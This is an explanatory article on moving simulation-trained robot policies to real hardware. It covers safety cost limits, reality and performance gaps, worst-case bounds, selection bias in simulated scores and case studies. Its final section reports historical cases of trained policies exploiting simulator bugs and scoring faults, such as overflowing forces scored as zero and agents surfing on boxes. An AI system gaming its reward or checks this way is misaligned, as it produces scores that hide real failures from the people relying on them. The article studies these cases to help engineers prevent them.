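# Moving decision policies from simulation to real systems: the safety risks and how to limit them

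## What it means to move a simulation-trained policy onto a real system

A policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The policy of a driverless warehouse vehicle, for instance, takes in sensor readings ten times a second and returns a steering angle and a speed. Engineers train many such policies in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, and then install them on the physical machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

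How well a policy transfers depends on the machine. Legged robots trained entirely in simulation now routinely walk on real ground with no further training, according to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), while robot arms that handle objects typically need some real data too. Engineers call a transfer without further training "zero-shot", but the label usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the target machine. They may still have used real measurements to adjust the simulator or choose which version of the policy to install. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) begins by noting that policies trained purely in simulation often prove unsafe or unreliable on hardware.

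### Learning by trial and error

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning. The engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, rather than programming the behaviour directly. An algorithm then searches for a policy that earns a high total score. The policy starts out acting more or less at random. The algorithm records its actions and scores, adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make actions that led to high scores more likely, and repeats this, often millions of times. Ding (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a simple reward function can still produce a highly intricate strategy. Reading the reward function is therefore a poor way to predict what the finished policy will do.

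A handful of terms describe the set-up.

| Term | Meaning | For the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the machine and its surroundings that affects what happens next | Its position and speed, the weight of its load, the grip of the floor, where each person stands |
| Observation | What the sensors report about the state | Laser distances and wheel speeds, but not the person behind a rack |
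| Action | The command the policy issues | A steering angle and a target speed |
| Reward | A number that scores progress on the task | 1 for each delivered pallet, minus a little for each second |
| Discount factor | A number, usually just below 1, that shrinks later rewards step by step | At 0.99, a pallet delivered 100 steps from now counts 0.37 |
| Safety cost | A number that counts harmful events or states | 1 whenever the vehicle touches a person |
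| Cost limit | The highest expected safety cost that the operator accepts | 0.001 per shift |

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an observation as a partly hidden or corrupted state. The policy has to work from this imperfect information, so many policies also use past observations.

Reward and safety cost could in principle be one number, with a large penalty for each collision. The trouble is that enough delivered pallets would then pay for a collision. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep the two apart, as is common in research on safe reinforcement learning: the algorithm maximises the reward, but only among policies whose expected cost stays under the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, turn this into a definition. Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, $\gamma_c$ for the discount factor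 on costs and $\ell$ for the cost limit. A policy $\pi$ is safe if

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\right] \le \ell ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many runs.

This guarantee is weaker than the everyday word "safe" suggests, because it limits only an average and so still allows harm. Without discounting, and if a shift ends at the first contact, a limit of 0.001 allows the vehicle to touch someone in one shift in a thousand. Discounting weakens the guarantee further. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a collision one minute into the run has a weight of about 0.002, so it barely counts. To judge a claim that a policy "meets its cost limit", a reader needs the discount factor as well as the limit.

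The cost function also measures only what its designers chose to include. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines safety to cover injury, damage, states from which a robot cannot recover, and instructions that are hazardous in themselves. A cost function that counts only collisions does not measure the last two.

### Why the training happens in simulation

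Speed is the most obvious reason to train in simulation. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a walking policy for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in 0.77 minutes on four graphics processors, with 4,096 simulated robots practising in parallel. Start-up and compilation add between 20 seconds and about three minutes. One of the fastest earlier methods takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Bohlinger and Peters have not yet done the slower work of putting the policy on a real G1.

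Experience also takes less time and labor to collect in simulation than on real robots. *Physical AI* reports that simulation produced 780,000 recorded robot runs for a humanoid model called GR00T N1 in 11 hours, while 50 people at 13 institutions needed a year to collect 76,000 real runs for the DROID dataset.

The third reason is safety. A learner that works by trial and error has to make errors, so to learn not to drive into people, the warehouse vehicle would have to drive into some, or come close. Tangri and Calliess observe that a simulator lets it do so at no real risk. But then no one has seen how the policy behaves near people outside the simulator.

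### The reality gap and the performance gap

Two different things go by the name of "the gap", and mixing them up leads to bad decisions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey first circulated in 2025, separate them with some notation. They write a robot's decision problem as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{O}, \gamma).$$

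A partially observable Markov decision process has a set of possible states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$ and observations $\mathcal{Z}$. Its transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the next state from the current state and action, and its sensor model $\mathcal{O}$ gives the observation from the state. It also has a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The simulator is one such process, $\mathcal{M}_s$, and the real environment is another, $\mathcal{M}_r$.

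The reality gap is the difference between these two environments. Its main parts are a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

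$D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The first formula compares where the simulated and real vehicles end up when they start in the same state and receive the same command, averaged over the situations that occur in reality. The second compares their sensor readings. Friction, motor delay, sensor noise and the behaviour of people each affect one or the other.

The performance gap belongs to a single policy. If $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$, then

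$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|\,J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\,\right| .$$

Two policies trained in the same simulator can have very different performance gaps, because the simulator's errors affect only the policies whose behaviour depends on them. Suppose the warehouse simulator draws every person as a grey cylinder. The perception gap is enormous for camera images, but a policy that steers by laser distances alone would barely be affected. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, so long as the policy is robust to the differences that remain.

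In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained visual navigation policies in two simulators and tested them on three four-legged robots. The policies trained in lower-fidelity simulation did better in the real world. More detailed physics slowed the simulator down, so the policies got less practice, and they also fitted themselves to details of the simulated physics that were wrong. This result is weak evidence about grippers, whose whole task is contact, because a navigating robot mostly has to avoid touching things.

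The reverse also holds, and matters more for safety: a small reality gap guarantees very little. Tangri and Calliess derive a worst-case bound on how far the real cost of a policy can exceed its simulated cost,

$$\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma_c}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma_c\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma_c}\right),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost in one step, $\varepsilon_0$ the mismatch in starting conditions and $\varepsilon_T$ the average mismatch in dynamics per step, both on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Take $c_{\max}=1$, $\gamma_c=0.99$, no mismatch at the start and a per-step mismatch of one in a thousand, which would be a superb simulator. The bound comes to 9.9. To bring it down to 0.001, the mismatch would have to shrink to about one in ten million. Real policies will usually do far better than the worst case, but nobody can get from "the simulator is accurate"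 to "the policy is safe" by this route alone.

### A limit met in simulation and broken in reality

The performance gap has two blind spots as a measure of safety. A vehicle that never leaves its parking bay has almost no performance gap, since it earns the same poor reward in both worlds. More seriously, the formula compares rewards and ignores costs. The safety problem needs a statement of its own. With $C_s(\pi)$ for the expected cost in simulation and $C_r(\pi)$ for the expected cost in reality, the dangerous case is

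$$C_s(\pi) \le \ell < C_r(\pi).$$

A simple calculation shows how easily this can happen. If the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5, full braking stops it in 0.41 metres. The reward falls with every second taken, so training favours late braking, and the policy learns to brake half a metre before a person. In simulation, the vehicle always stops 9 centimetres short. The real floor is dusty and has a coefficient of 0.3, so the vehicle needs 0.68 metres to stop and is still moving at about 1 metre per second when it reaches the person. Deliveries still run almost exactly as fast as the simulator predicted.

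As and colleagues saw the same pattern on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. They trained policies with domain randomisation, which uses many simulators whose physical parameters vary at random. These policies met the cost limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the hardware. They ran only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot, which is enough to expose a large violation but not to measure a failure rate. On the robot, reward dropped about as much with plain randomisation as with the more cautious training method that As and colleagues propose, but only the cautious method kept within the limit. An engineer who compared rewards alone would have rated the two about equal. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot arm's policy may likewise still place objects accurately after transfer while breaking the limits on force.

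The violation doesn't show up in the simulator because the simulator's cost estimate is wrong. Without other evidence, it first appears when the policy runs on the real system, with people nearby. Tangri and Calliess describe current practice as a choice between unquantified judgment and trial runs of the policy whose safety is in doubt.

### What "without safety restrictions" means

A deployment is unrestricted when the policy's commands go straight to the motors and nothing is in place to block a bad command or limit the harm it causes.

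- **Limits on actions.** The policy can command any speed the motors can deliver, anywhere in the building.
- **An independent override.** No separate monitor, such as a laser scanner wired to the brakes, can overrule the policy when a person is close. (Engineers call such a monitor runtime assurance.)
- **A fallback.** If the sensors fail or the radio link drops, the vehicle has no simpler behaviour to switch to, such as rolling gently to a stop.
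- **Staged exposure.** The vehicle goes directly into a busy shift, with no earlier runs in an empty aisle at night.

The robot in *Agentic RSR* (2026) does not execute any action that violates its action limits or leaves a safe workspace, both set for the particular robot and task. A wrong policy on such a robot more often leads to a refused command than an accident. In a deployment without these restrictions, safety depends entirely on $C_r(\pi)$ being below its limit, and nobody has measured $C_r(\pi)$.

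Aljalbout and colleagues point out that safety mechanisms such as virtual walls widen the reality gap, because they are common on real robots but rare in simulators. The policy encounters interventions that were absent from its training and may respond badly to them. The researchers recommend running matching software, including safety checks, in simulation and on the robot.

### The systems concerned, and the order of the work

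Much of the research uses legged robots and robot arms, both of which can injure bystanders. Among aircraft, small drones have the most advanced public demonstrations, in which simulation-trained policies beat human champions at racing. Road vehicles can endanger strangers who never agreed to take part. In healthcare, which As and colleagues list among the uses of reinforcement learning, the simulator models a patient instead of a physical environment. In particle accelerators, a faulty policy is most likely to damage expensive equipment. Software agents trained on simulated users have no body, but they can still delete real files or spend real money.

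Anyone deploying such a policy, or deciding whether to allow its deployment, can start by finding where the simulator differs from the real system. Simulated scores then need to be adjusted downward, because a policy chosen for its high score often got part of that score from the simulator's errors. Training can make the policy tolerate some of the remaining error. The next step is to measure whether simulated scores predict real ones and to estimate, from the few trials a real machine allows, how often the chosen policy fails in reality. Restricting the policy and releasing it in stages limit the harm from failures that the measurements missed. Policies trained on simulated people, patients or software need separate treatment because their simulators are based on much less settled physics. Legal rules and technical standards come last because they require evidence from the earlier steps,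 though deployers benefit from reading them before starting.

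## Finding where the simulator departs from reality

In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap into more than a dozen separate errors. Each shows up differently on the hardware and needs its own test, so a list is a practical place to start. The first three columns of the table below condense the survey. The last column applies each error to the warehouse vehicle or, where touch matters, to a robot arm.

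| Source of error | Usual simplification | How it shows on hardware | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Objects touch at points, with simplified friction | Grasps slip or become unstable | The arm drops a load or presses too hard |
| Friction and mass | One assumed value for each | Motions overshoot or fall short | The vehicle stops too late |
| Flexible parts | Rigid links, ideal joints | Bending and vibration | A raised load swings into a rack |
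| Battery | Constant voltage | Less torque than the policy commands | The vehicle stalls in a crossing |
| Wear and heat | Parts stay as new | Performance drifts, vibration appears | Braking weakens after the tests are over |
| Sensors | Clean signals with simple random noise | Missing or misplaced objects | The vehicle doesn't slow for a person |
| Motors and their controllers | Commands take effect fully and at once | Late, jerky or unstable movement | A steering correction comes late and the vehicle swings wide |
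| Communication | No delays or lost messages | Freezing, slowdown, jerky fallback motion | The vehicle acts on a position it has already left |
| Numerical integration | Time advances in fixed jumps | Errors build up over long tasks | A movement that was stable in simulation starts to oscillate |
| People | Fixed paths and basic reactions | The policy relies on reactions that never come | The vehicle drives on because simulated people always stepped aside |

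### Contact, friction, batteries and wear

Contact is hard to simulate accurately. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two touching surfaces can suddenly stick, slip or separate. Simulators approximate this behaviour with point contacts and springs because the full calculation would take too long. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoid robots, lists errors in contact and motor modelling among the main failures its developers encountered when moving policies to hardware, along with policies that commanded motions the real motors could not follow.

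Simulators often model friction as a single number, but it varies from place to place. The driving simulator CARLA renders detailed street scenes but poorly reproduces the changing grip between tyre and road. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) links this to unstable driving on slippery surfaces. Using one corrected value doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's example, a walking robot's sensors may report exactly the same state on snow and on dry ground, yet the same command has different results. The warehouse vehicle has the same problem on its dusty floor, because its laser distances and wheel speeds don't reveal the dust until the wheels start to slip.

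Simulators usually treat robot arms as perfectly stiff, but real arms bend and vibrate under load and have some play in their joints, so the gripper is not exactly where the joint angles imply. Battery voltage also drops under load, which reduces motor torque. The machine therefore produces less torque than the simulator predicts during hard manoeuvres, when safety may depend on it. Because voltage also varies with the battery's temperature and age, a trial with a new, fully charged battery will overstate how well the machine performs in later use.

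A simulator that was once correct can become wrong as the robot wears. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that a robot built for research on learning gradually wore holes in its own feet during training. Even two robots of the same design differ. In *Physical Atari* (2026), researchers swapped a robot's body for another of the same kind after six hours of learning, and the small differences between them measurably changed performance. An inventory of the simulator's errors made on one warehouse vehicle is therefore a poor guide to the twentieth vehicle in the fleet, or to the same vehicle a year later. Heat acts much faster than wear. *SLIM* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with an arm on its back that walked in unpredictable and dangerous ways when a leg motor got very hot, so the researchers checked motor temperatures during trials and took breaks.

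### Sensing, actuation and delay

Many simulators imitate sensor noise by adding a small, independent random error to each reading, which a policy can average away. But real errors tend to cluster. A depth camera loses a whole strip of the image along the edge of an object, and a laser scanner's signal depends on the material it hits and the angle. If the warehouse scanner misses a person in dark clothing, it may well miss the same person in the next ten readings, in which case averaging won't help.

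*UEREBot* (2026) illustrates the combined effect. Its four-legged robot had to dodge fast-moving obstacles in 200 real trials, indoors and outdoors. Success rates ranged from 64% to 75% depending on the measure, all lower than in simulation. The researchers attribute the drop to noisy and missing measurements, brief occlusions, and ground contact that is more complex than in simulation. They did not test these causes separately, so the trials don't show which one to fix first.

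Most simulators leave out some of what happens between the policy's command and the motor's movement. Real motors respond with a lag and don't move when a command is very small. The manufacturer's firmware also filters the signal and caps current and voltage, usually in ways the customer cannot inspect. Engineers can still measure the combined effect by sending the motor a sudden command, recording its response, and comparing the curve with the simulated one.

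Delay needs its own measurement because simulators often leave it out. Many pause the simulated world while the policy computes its next action. In simulation, the warehouse vehicle in the earlier example stopped 9 centimetres short of a person. At 2 metres per second, a total delay of 45 milliseconds between laser reading and brake uses up that margin, even on a clean floor. After a simulated air-hockey contest, the organisers ran the three best entries on a real robot, where play continues while the policy computes. They warn in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) that trajectories that were reasonable in simulation may become unsafe on the real robot, and they considered a safety layer essential to protect the machine.

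### Numerical integration and simulated people

A simulator computes motion in time steps of about a millisecond, assuming a simple pattern of change during each one. Shorter steps reduce the error from this assumption but slow the simulation. This is one of the few simulator errors that an engineer can check for without the real machine, by halving the time step, running the same policy again and seeing whether its measured safety changes. If it does, part of the simulated result came from the approximation. Policies can also learn to exploit such errors, which inflates their scores.

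No such check exists for people. Aljalbout and colleagues note that human behaviour depends on context and is often irrational, while simulated humans follow predefined patterns with basic reactions to the robot. A real warehouse worker may step back into the aisle to pick up a dropped glove. (Simulated users and patients, on whom some policies depend entirely, raise this problem in a sharper form.)

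### Replaying real actions in the simulator

If the machine already runs under a human driver or an older controller, its logs offer a cheap test called offline replay. The engineer records the states and commands of a real run, places the simulated machine in the same starting state, and feeds it the same commands in the same order. No policy reacts to anything during the replay. The two trajectories would coincide in a perfect simulator, and the offline replay error measures how far they drift apart:

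$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\,s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\,\right\|^2 .$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $s_t^{\text{sim}}$ and $s_t^{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real states at step $t$. Aljalbout and colleagues regard a high value as a strong sign of a large reality gap. A low value is much weaker evidence of a small gap, because the log covers only the states the logged driver or policy visited.

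The warehouse vehicle shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the log comes from a human driver who never brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared. Braking that gently needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.1. Both the simulated floor, at 0.5, and the real dusty floor, at 0.3, provide more than that, so the vehicle slows the same way on both and the replay error is close to zero. But the new policy brakes as hard as the grip allows, and the two stopping distances then differ by 27 centimetres. A log with a few emergency stops in an empty, dusty aisle would have exposed the error.

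The formula can also hide a large mismatch that lasts only a tenth of a second, because it averages it with thousands of steps where the error is small. It also adds metres to radians unless someone rescales them. Plotting each variable's error over time helps with both problems. Small errors also accumulate because nothing corrects the simulated machine during the replay, so a simulated humanoid may fall over even though the physics is nearly right. Restarting the replay from the recorded state every second or so helps with this. Replay compares states, so camera images need a separate comparison between real and simulated pictures.

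Logs of hard manoeuvres are the most informative, but recording them can break the machine. This happened with *ASAP* (2025), a method that uses real recordings to correct a simulator. Correcting all 23 joints of the Unitree G1 humanoid would have required more than 400 recorded motion clips. The fast movements overheated the joint motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The researchers settled for 100 clips and corrected only the ankles, where an unusual linkage makes the simulator especially inaccurate. The *SLIM* team also had problems with damaged gears in the arm's motors. As one precaution, the team tested the arm on a tabletop and the legs without the arm before combining them. Testing the parts separately also makes it much easier to tell which part of the simulator is wrong.

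Such losses can be avoided. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports that a light research robot fell 38 times on concrete and unpaved ground with only two hardware failures, both from loose screws and glue. How hard an engineer can push a real robot to find the simulator's errors depends a good deal on how well the robot withstands falls.

### How small errors add up

Replay measures the drift in one recorded run, while the earlier worst-case bound from Tangri and Calliess covers a whole deployment. The bound can be derived in four steps, which show why it grows so quickly. When the same policy runs in simulation and in reality, $\delta_t$ measures how far apart the two are after $t$ steps, again from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

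1. At the start, the worlds differ by the mismatch in starting conditions, so $\delta_0 = \varepsilon_0$.
2. Every further step adds at most the one-step error of the simulator, $\varepsilon_T$. After $t$ steps, $\delta_t \le \varepsilon_0 + t\,\varepsilon_T$.
3. The cost of a single step lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$, so the expected costs at step $t$ differ by at most $c_{\max}\,\delta_t$.
4. Weighting each step by the discount factor on costs, here written $\gamma$, and adding them all up gives

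$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_{\max}\,(\varepsilon_0 + t\,\varepsilon_T) \;=\; \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The derivation treats the one-step error as constant. Tangri and Calliess instead average it over the states that the policy visits in simulation, and get the same result. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also derives a bound of this type as a discounted sum of one-step errors, but over the states that the policy visits in the real environment.

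If the one-step error rises from 0.1% to 1% ($\varepsilon_T=0.01$), with $c_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_0=0$ as before, the bound rises from 9.9 to $100 \times 0.99 = 99$. The highest possible total cost for any policy is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The bound therefore allows a policy with a simulated cost of zero to have a real cost of 99, which is almost no guarantee.

The formula is too pessimistic, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show where the excess comes from. The second step of the derivation adds 1% every time, so after 100 steps the two worlds have nothing in common, and after 200 steps they differ by 200%, which is impossible. In fact each step can only spoil 1% of whatever overlap is left. After 100 steps, about 37% of it remains. If the one-step error is at most 1% in every state, the corrected bound is

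$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} - \frac{1}{1-0.99\times 0.99} \approx 49.7 .$$

Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of worlds that reaches this bound, so no better general bound exists. Expressed as penalties, the simulated machine in their example runs without trouble forever, while the real one has a 1% chance at every step of a permanent failure that carries a penalty of 1 per step. At ten steps a second, that failure arrives after ten seconds on average. A simulator with "a 1% error" can therefore leave out something disastrous and frequent. For a better simulator, with an error of one in a thousand, the correction only lowers the bound from 9.9 to 9.0.

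The percentage is also easy to misread. It measures overlap between probability distributions, so an error of 1% does not mean that friction is 1% off. It also ignores distance. A simulator without randomness that misplaces the vehicle by one millimetre at every step has an error of 100%, the same as if it misplaced it by ten metres. This makes $\varepsilon_T$ very hard to use as a practical measure of quality.

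Policies often transfer better than we would expect from these numbers, partly because a simulator error matters only in situations the policy reaches. *Memphis* (2026), a case study on building a simulated task for an AI agent from a real attempt, proves a bound that weights each error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. The paper does not estimate the one-step errors and acknowledges that the bound therefore gives no numerical guarantee. Feedback also helps. If a real vehicle drifts slightly left of its simulated position, the policy receives the new position and steers back, so the error shrinks instead of accumulating. The worst case assumes failures that no steering can correct.

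*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) reports a test of a simulation-trained policy on a Unitree G1 robot, with no fine-tuning. The robot stood on a soft mattress, a surface absent from its training, and kept its balance while crouching and moving its arms with both feet down. The researchers add that stable walking on the mattress would still need dedicated training.

### A video game and an interceptor aircraft

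Transfer can also fail almost completely, as Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*. Their test platform costs under 400 dollars, not counting the computers. One computer runs the video game Breakout. A second receives images of the screen from a camera and sends key presses through an emulated keyboard. The researchers trained an agent for 10 million steps in an ordinary simulation of the game, then tested it over 100 games in each of three set-ups. The first was the simulation, the second used camera images but the game still waited for each move, and the third was the full system, in which the game did not wait. They scaled the scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, then averaged the middle half of the scores.

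| Agent | Simulation | Camera images, game waits | Full real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation | 11.6 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Trained in the set-up where it was tested | 11.6 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The second row rules out the explanation that the real game was unplayable. The camera image was slightly blurred, darker and distorted, which would hardly trouble a human player, yet this alone reduced the agent to the level of random play. Because the score could fall no further, the experiment cannot show how much harm the missing delay does. Training on the real system did not remove the fragility. When the researchers shifted the cropped camera picture by 5 pixels, the scores of 0.65 and 0.49 both dropped to 0.02. Warehouse cameras commonly get knocked slightly out of place, so a real deployment could face a similar shift. The researchers tested only one game and one standard learning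 algorithm, however, and the drop may be a different size for a policy trained for robustness.

The second case is a small fixed-wing aircraft for intercepting attack drones. Its policy sets throttle and control surfaces directly, bypassing the autopilot. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) identify timing as one of their key insights. They had trained the policy with 40 to 50 updates a second, but in early flights the onboard software delivered only 10 to 20. At 25 metres per second, the aircraft travels half a metre between updates at 50 a second, but 2.5 metres at 10 a second. A successful interception requires coming within 3 metres. They did not compare the two rates in controlled flights, so the share of early failures due to timing is unknown. Developers can check for this mismatch on the ground by logging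 when the messages arrive.

They also separated the possible causes of failure. The software drew an imaginary target into the aircraft's camera data, which tested the flying without the unreliable target detector. The aircraft passed through a stationary imaginary target in five of six attempts and came within 3 metres of a moving one in four of eight. Against a real aircraft, it succeeded in three of six. In one of the three failures, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, and the policy steered the aircraft towards it. The simulation had included missed detections but no false ones.

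Two further surprises came from how training runs begin and end. An early version of the policy received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. On the real aircraft, that clock kept running while the pilot had control and soon passed any value seen in training, which led to unpredictable behaviour. Simulated runs also stopped at the moment of interception, whereas the real aircraft flew on and turned sharply to find the target again, which had never happened in simulation.

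After the flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues found a bug in the simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy transferred anyway, which they take as a sign of its robustness. The direction of the error probably helped, because the real aircraft turned more readily than the simulated one. A bug that made turning twice as easy would have trained the policy to rely on turns the real aircraft could not make.

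## Recognising why simulated scores are too high

The bug in the interceptor's simulator probably made the policy's simulated scores too low. Other errors make scores too high. The two kinds of error don't cancel out over many policies, because developers deploy the policy with the highest simulated score, and errors that raise a policy's score make it more likely to be chosen. Training makes this worse by steering policies towards any simulator fault that raises the score. Hazards missing from the simulator also inflate scores, because no policy loses points for handling them badly.

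### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a team has trained 100 candidate policies for the warehouse vehicle, and every one of them would succeed in 80% of real shifts. The simulator's score for each policy is off by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-scoring policy scores about $80 + 2.5 \times 5 = 92.5\%$. Its failure rate appears to be 7.5% but is actually 20%.

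The inflation grows with the number of candidates compared. The top scorer among 10 candidates would score about 87.7%, and the top scorer among 1,000 about 96.2%, even though every candidate still succeeds 80% of the time. A reviewer should therefore ask how many policies, settings and training runs the team compared before choosing the final policy.

The source of the 5 points also matters. If the team scored each policy on only 64 simulated runs, chance alone produces errors of that size, and a few thousand fresh runs would bring the winner's score back to about 80%. If the simulator's physics is wrong in a way that favours this policy, more runs will still give about 92.5%, only with a smaller margin of error.

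Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If real success rates also vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner scores about 97.7% and really succeeds about 88.9% of the time. The expected real score is

$$m + \frac{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sim}}^2}\,(\text{simulated score} - m),$$

where $m$ is the average over all candidates, $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ the spread of their real quality and $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$ the spread of the simulator's errors. With equal spreads, half of the lead disappears. A team can't know $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$ without some real trials, but trying a few plausible values shows how large the discount might be.

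### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this systematic overestimate simulation optimisation bias. They start from a developer who doesn't know the real friction, masses and delays. The developer draws $n$ random sets of plausible values, $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, builds a simulator from each, and looks for the policy with the best average score. If $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the expected score of policy $\theta$ in simulator $\xi$, that average is

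$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i),$$

and the bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] .$$

The first term is the winning score the developer can expect to see. The second is the best average score that any single policy can achieve over all the plausible simulators. Muratore and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that $b$ is never negative.

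1. Take any fixed policy $\theta'$. In every draw, the winner scores at least as well as $\theta'$ on the same simulators, or it would not have won.
2. This remains true after averaging over all possible draws, so $\mathbb{E}[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat J_n(\theta')]$.
3. Randomly drawn simulators give the right score for a fixed policy on average, so the right-hand side equals $\mathbb{E}[J(\theta',\xi)]$.
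4. Since $\theta'$ could be any policy, it could be the best one. The average of the maxima is therefore at least the maximum of the averages.

Suppose a warehouse floor is equally likely to be clean or dusty. A late-braking policy succeeds in 90% of shifts on a clean floor and 60% on a dusty one. A cautious policy succeeds in only 60% on a clean floor, because it misses its delivery targets, and 90% on a dusty one. Each policy averages 75%. A developer who builds one simulator with a randomly chosen floor, then picks the policy that scores better in it, will always report 90%, a bias of 15 points. If the developer instead averages each policy's scores over two randomly drawn simulators, there is a 50% chance that the pair includes one floor of each type, in which case both policies score 75%. The expected winning score falls to 82.5% and the bias to 7.5 points.

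Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that the expected bias generally shrinks as the number of simulators grows. But this bias is measured relative to the range of simulators the developer chose to draw from, so extra draws don't help if the real floor is oily and no simulated floor is. The winning policy's own shortfall is also usually larger than $b$, because the winner is rarely the truly best policy.

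For the same reason, a selected policy's simulated safety cost tends to be too low. The lowest simulated cost among the candidates is probably partly due to error. Applying a cost limit creates the same bias, because policies with underestimated costs are more likely to pass.

### Training that exploits the simulator's faults

In the example of the hundred policies, the winner was merely lucky. Training goes further than picking a lucky winner, because it repeatedly adjusts a policy in whatever direction raises its score. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, point out that nothing makes an optimisation algorithm avoid a badly modelled effect that improves performance. Most engineers, by contrast, know roughly where their simulator is unreliable and avoid designs that depend on those parts.

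*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary the best-scoring designs over many generations. In 1997, one of these researchers, Robert Feldt, tried to evolve software to control the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They created forces so large that the number overflowed and was sometimes recorded as zero. Because the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, a catastrophic force could receive a perfect score. A safety penalty with a similar fault would be zero when the harm was greatest.

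In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated animals made of blocks. Lehman and colleagues report that some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in numerical integration gave them free energy. Jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. Sims concluded that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug in the simulation. In later work with soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution then produced tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them back up and along. Halving the time step, the check described earlier, would probably have exposed this bug.

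Reinforcement learning produces the same behaviour, sometimes only after long training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to lock the ramps far from their shelter, which the researchers expected to be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders had learned to lock the ramps after roughly 130 million games, so a team that stopped training there would not have seen the fault.

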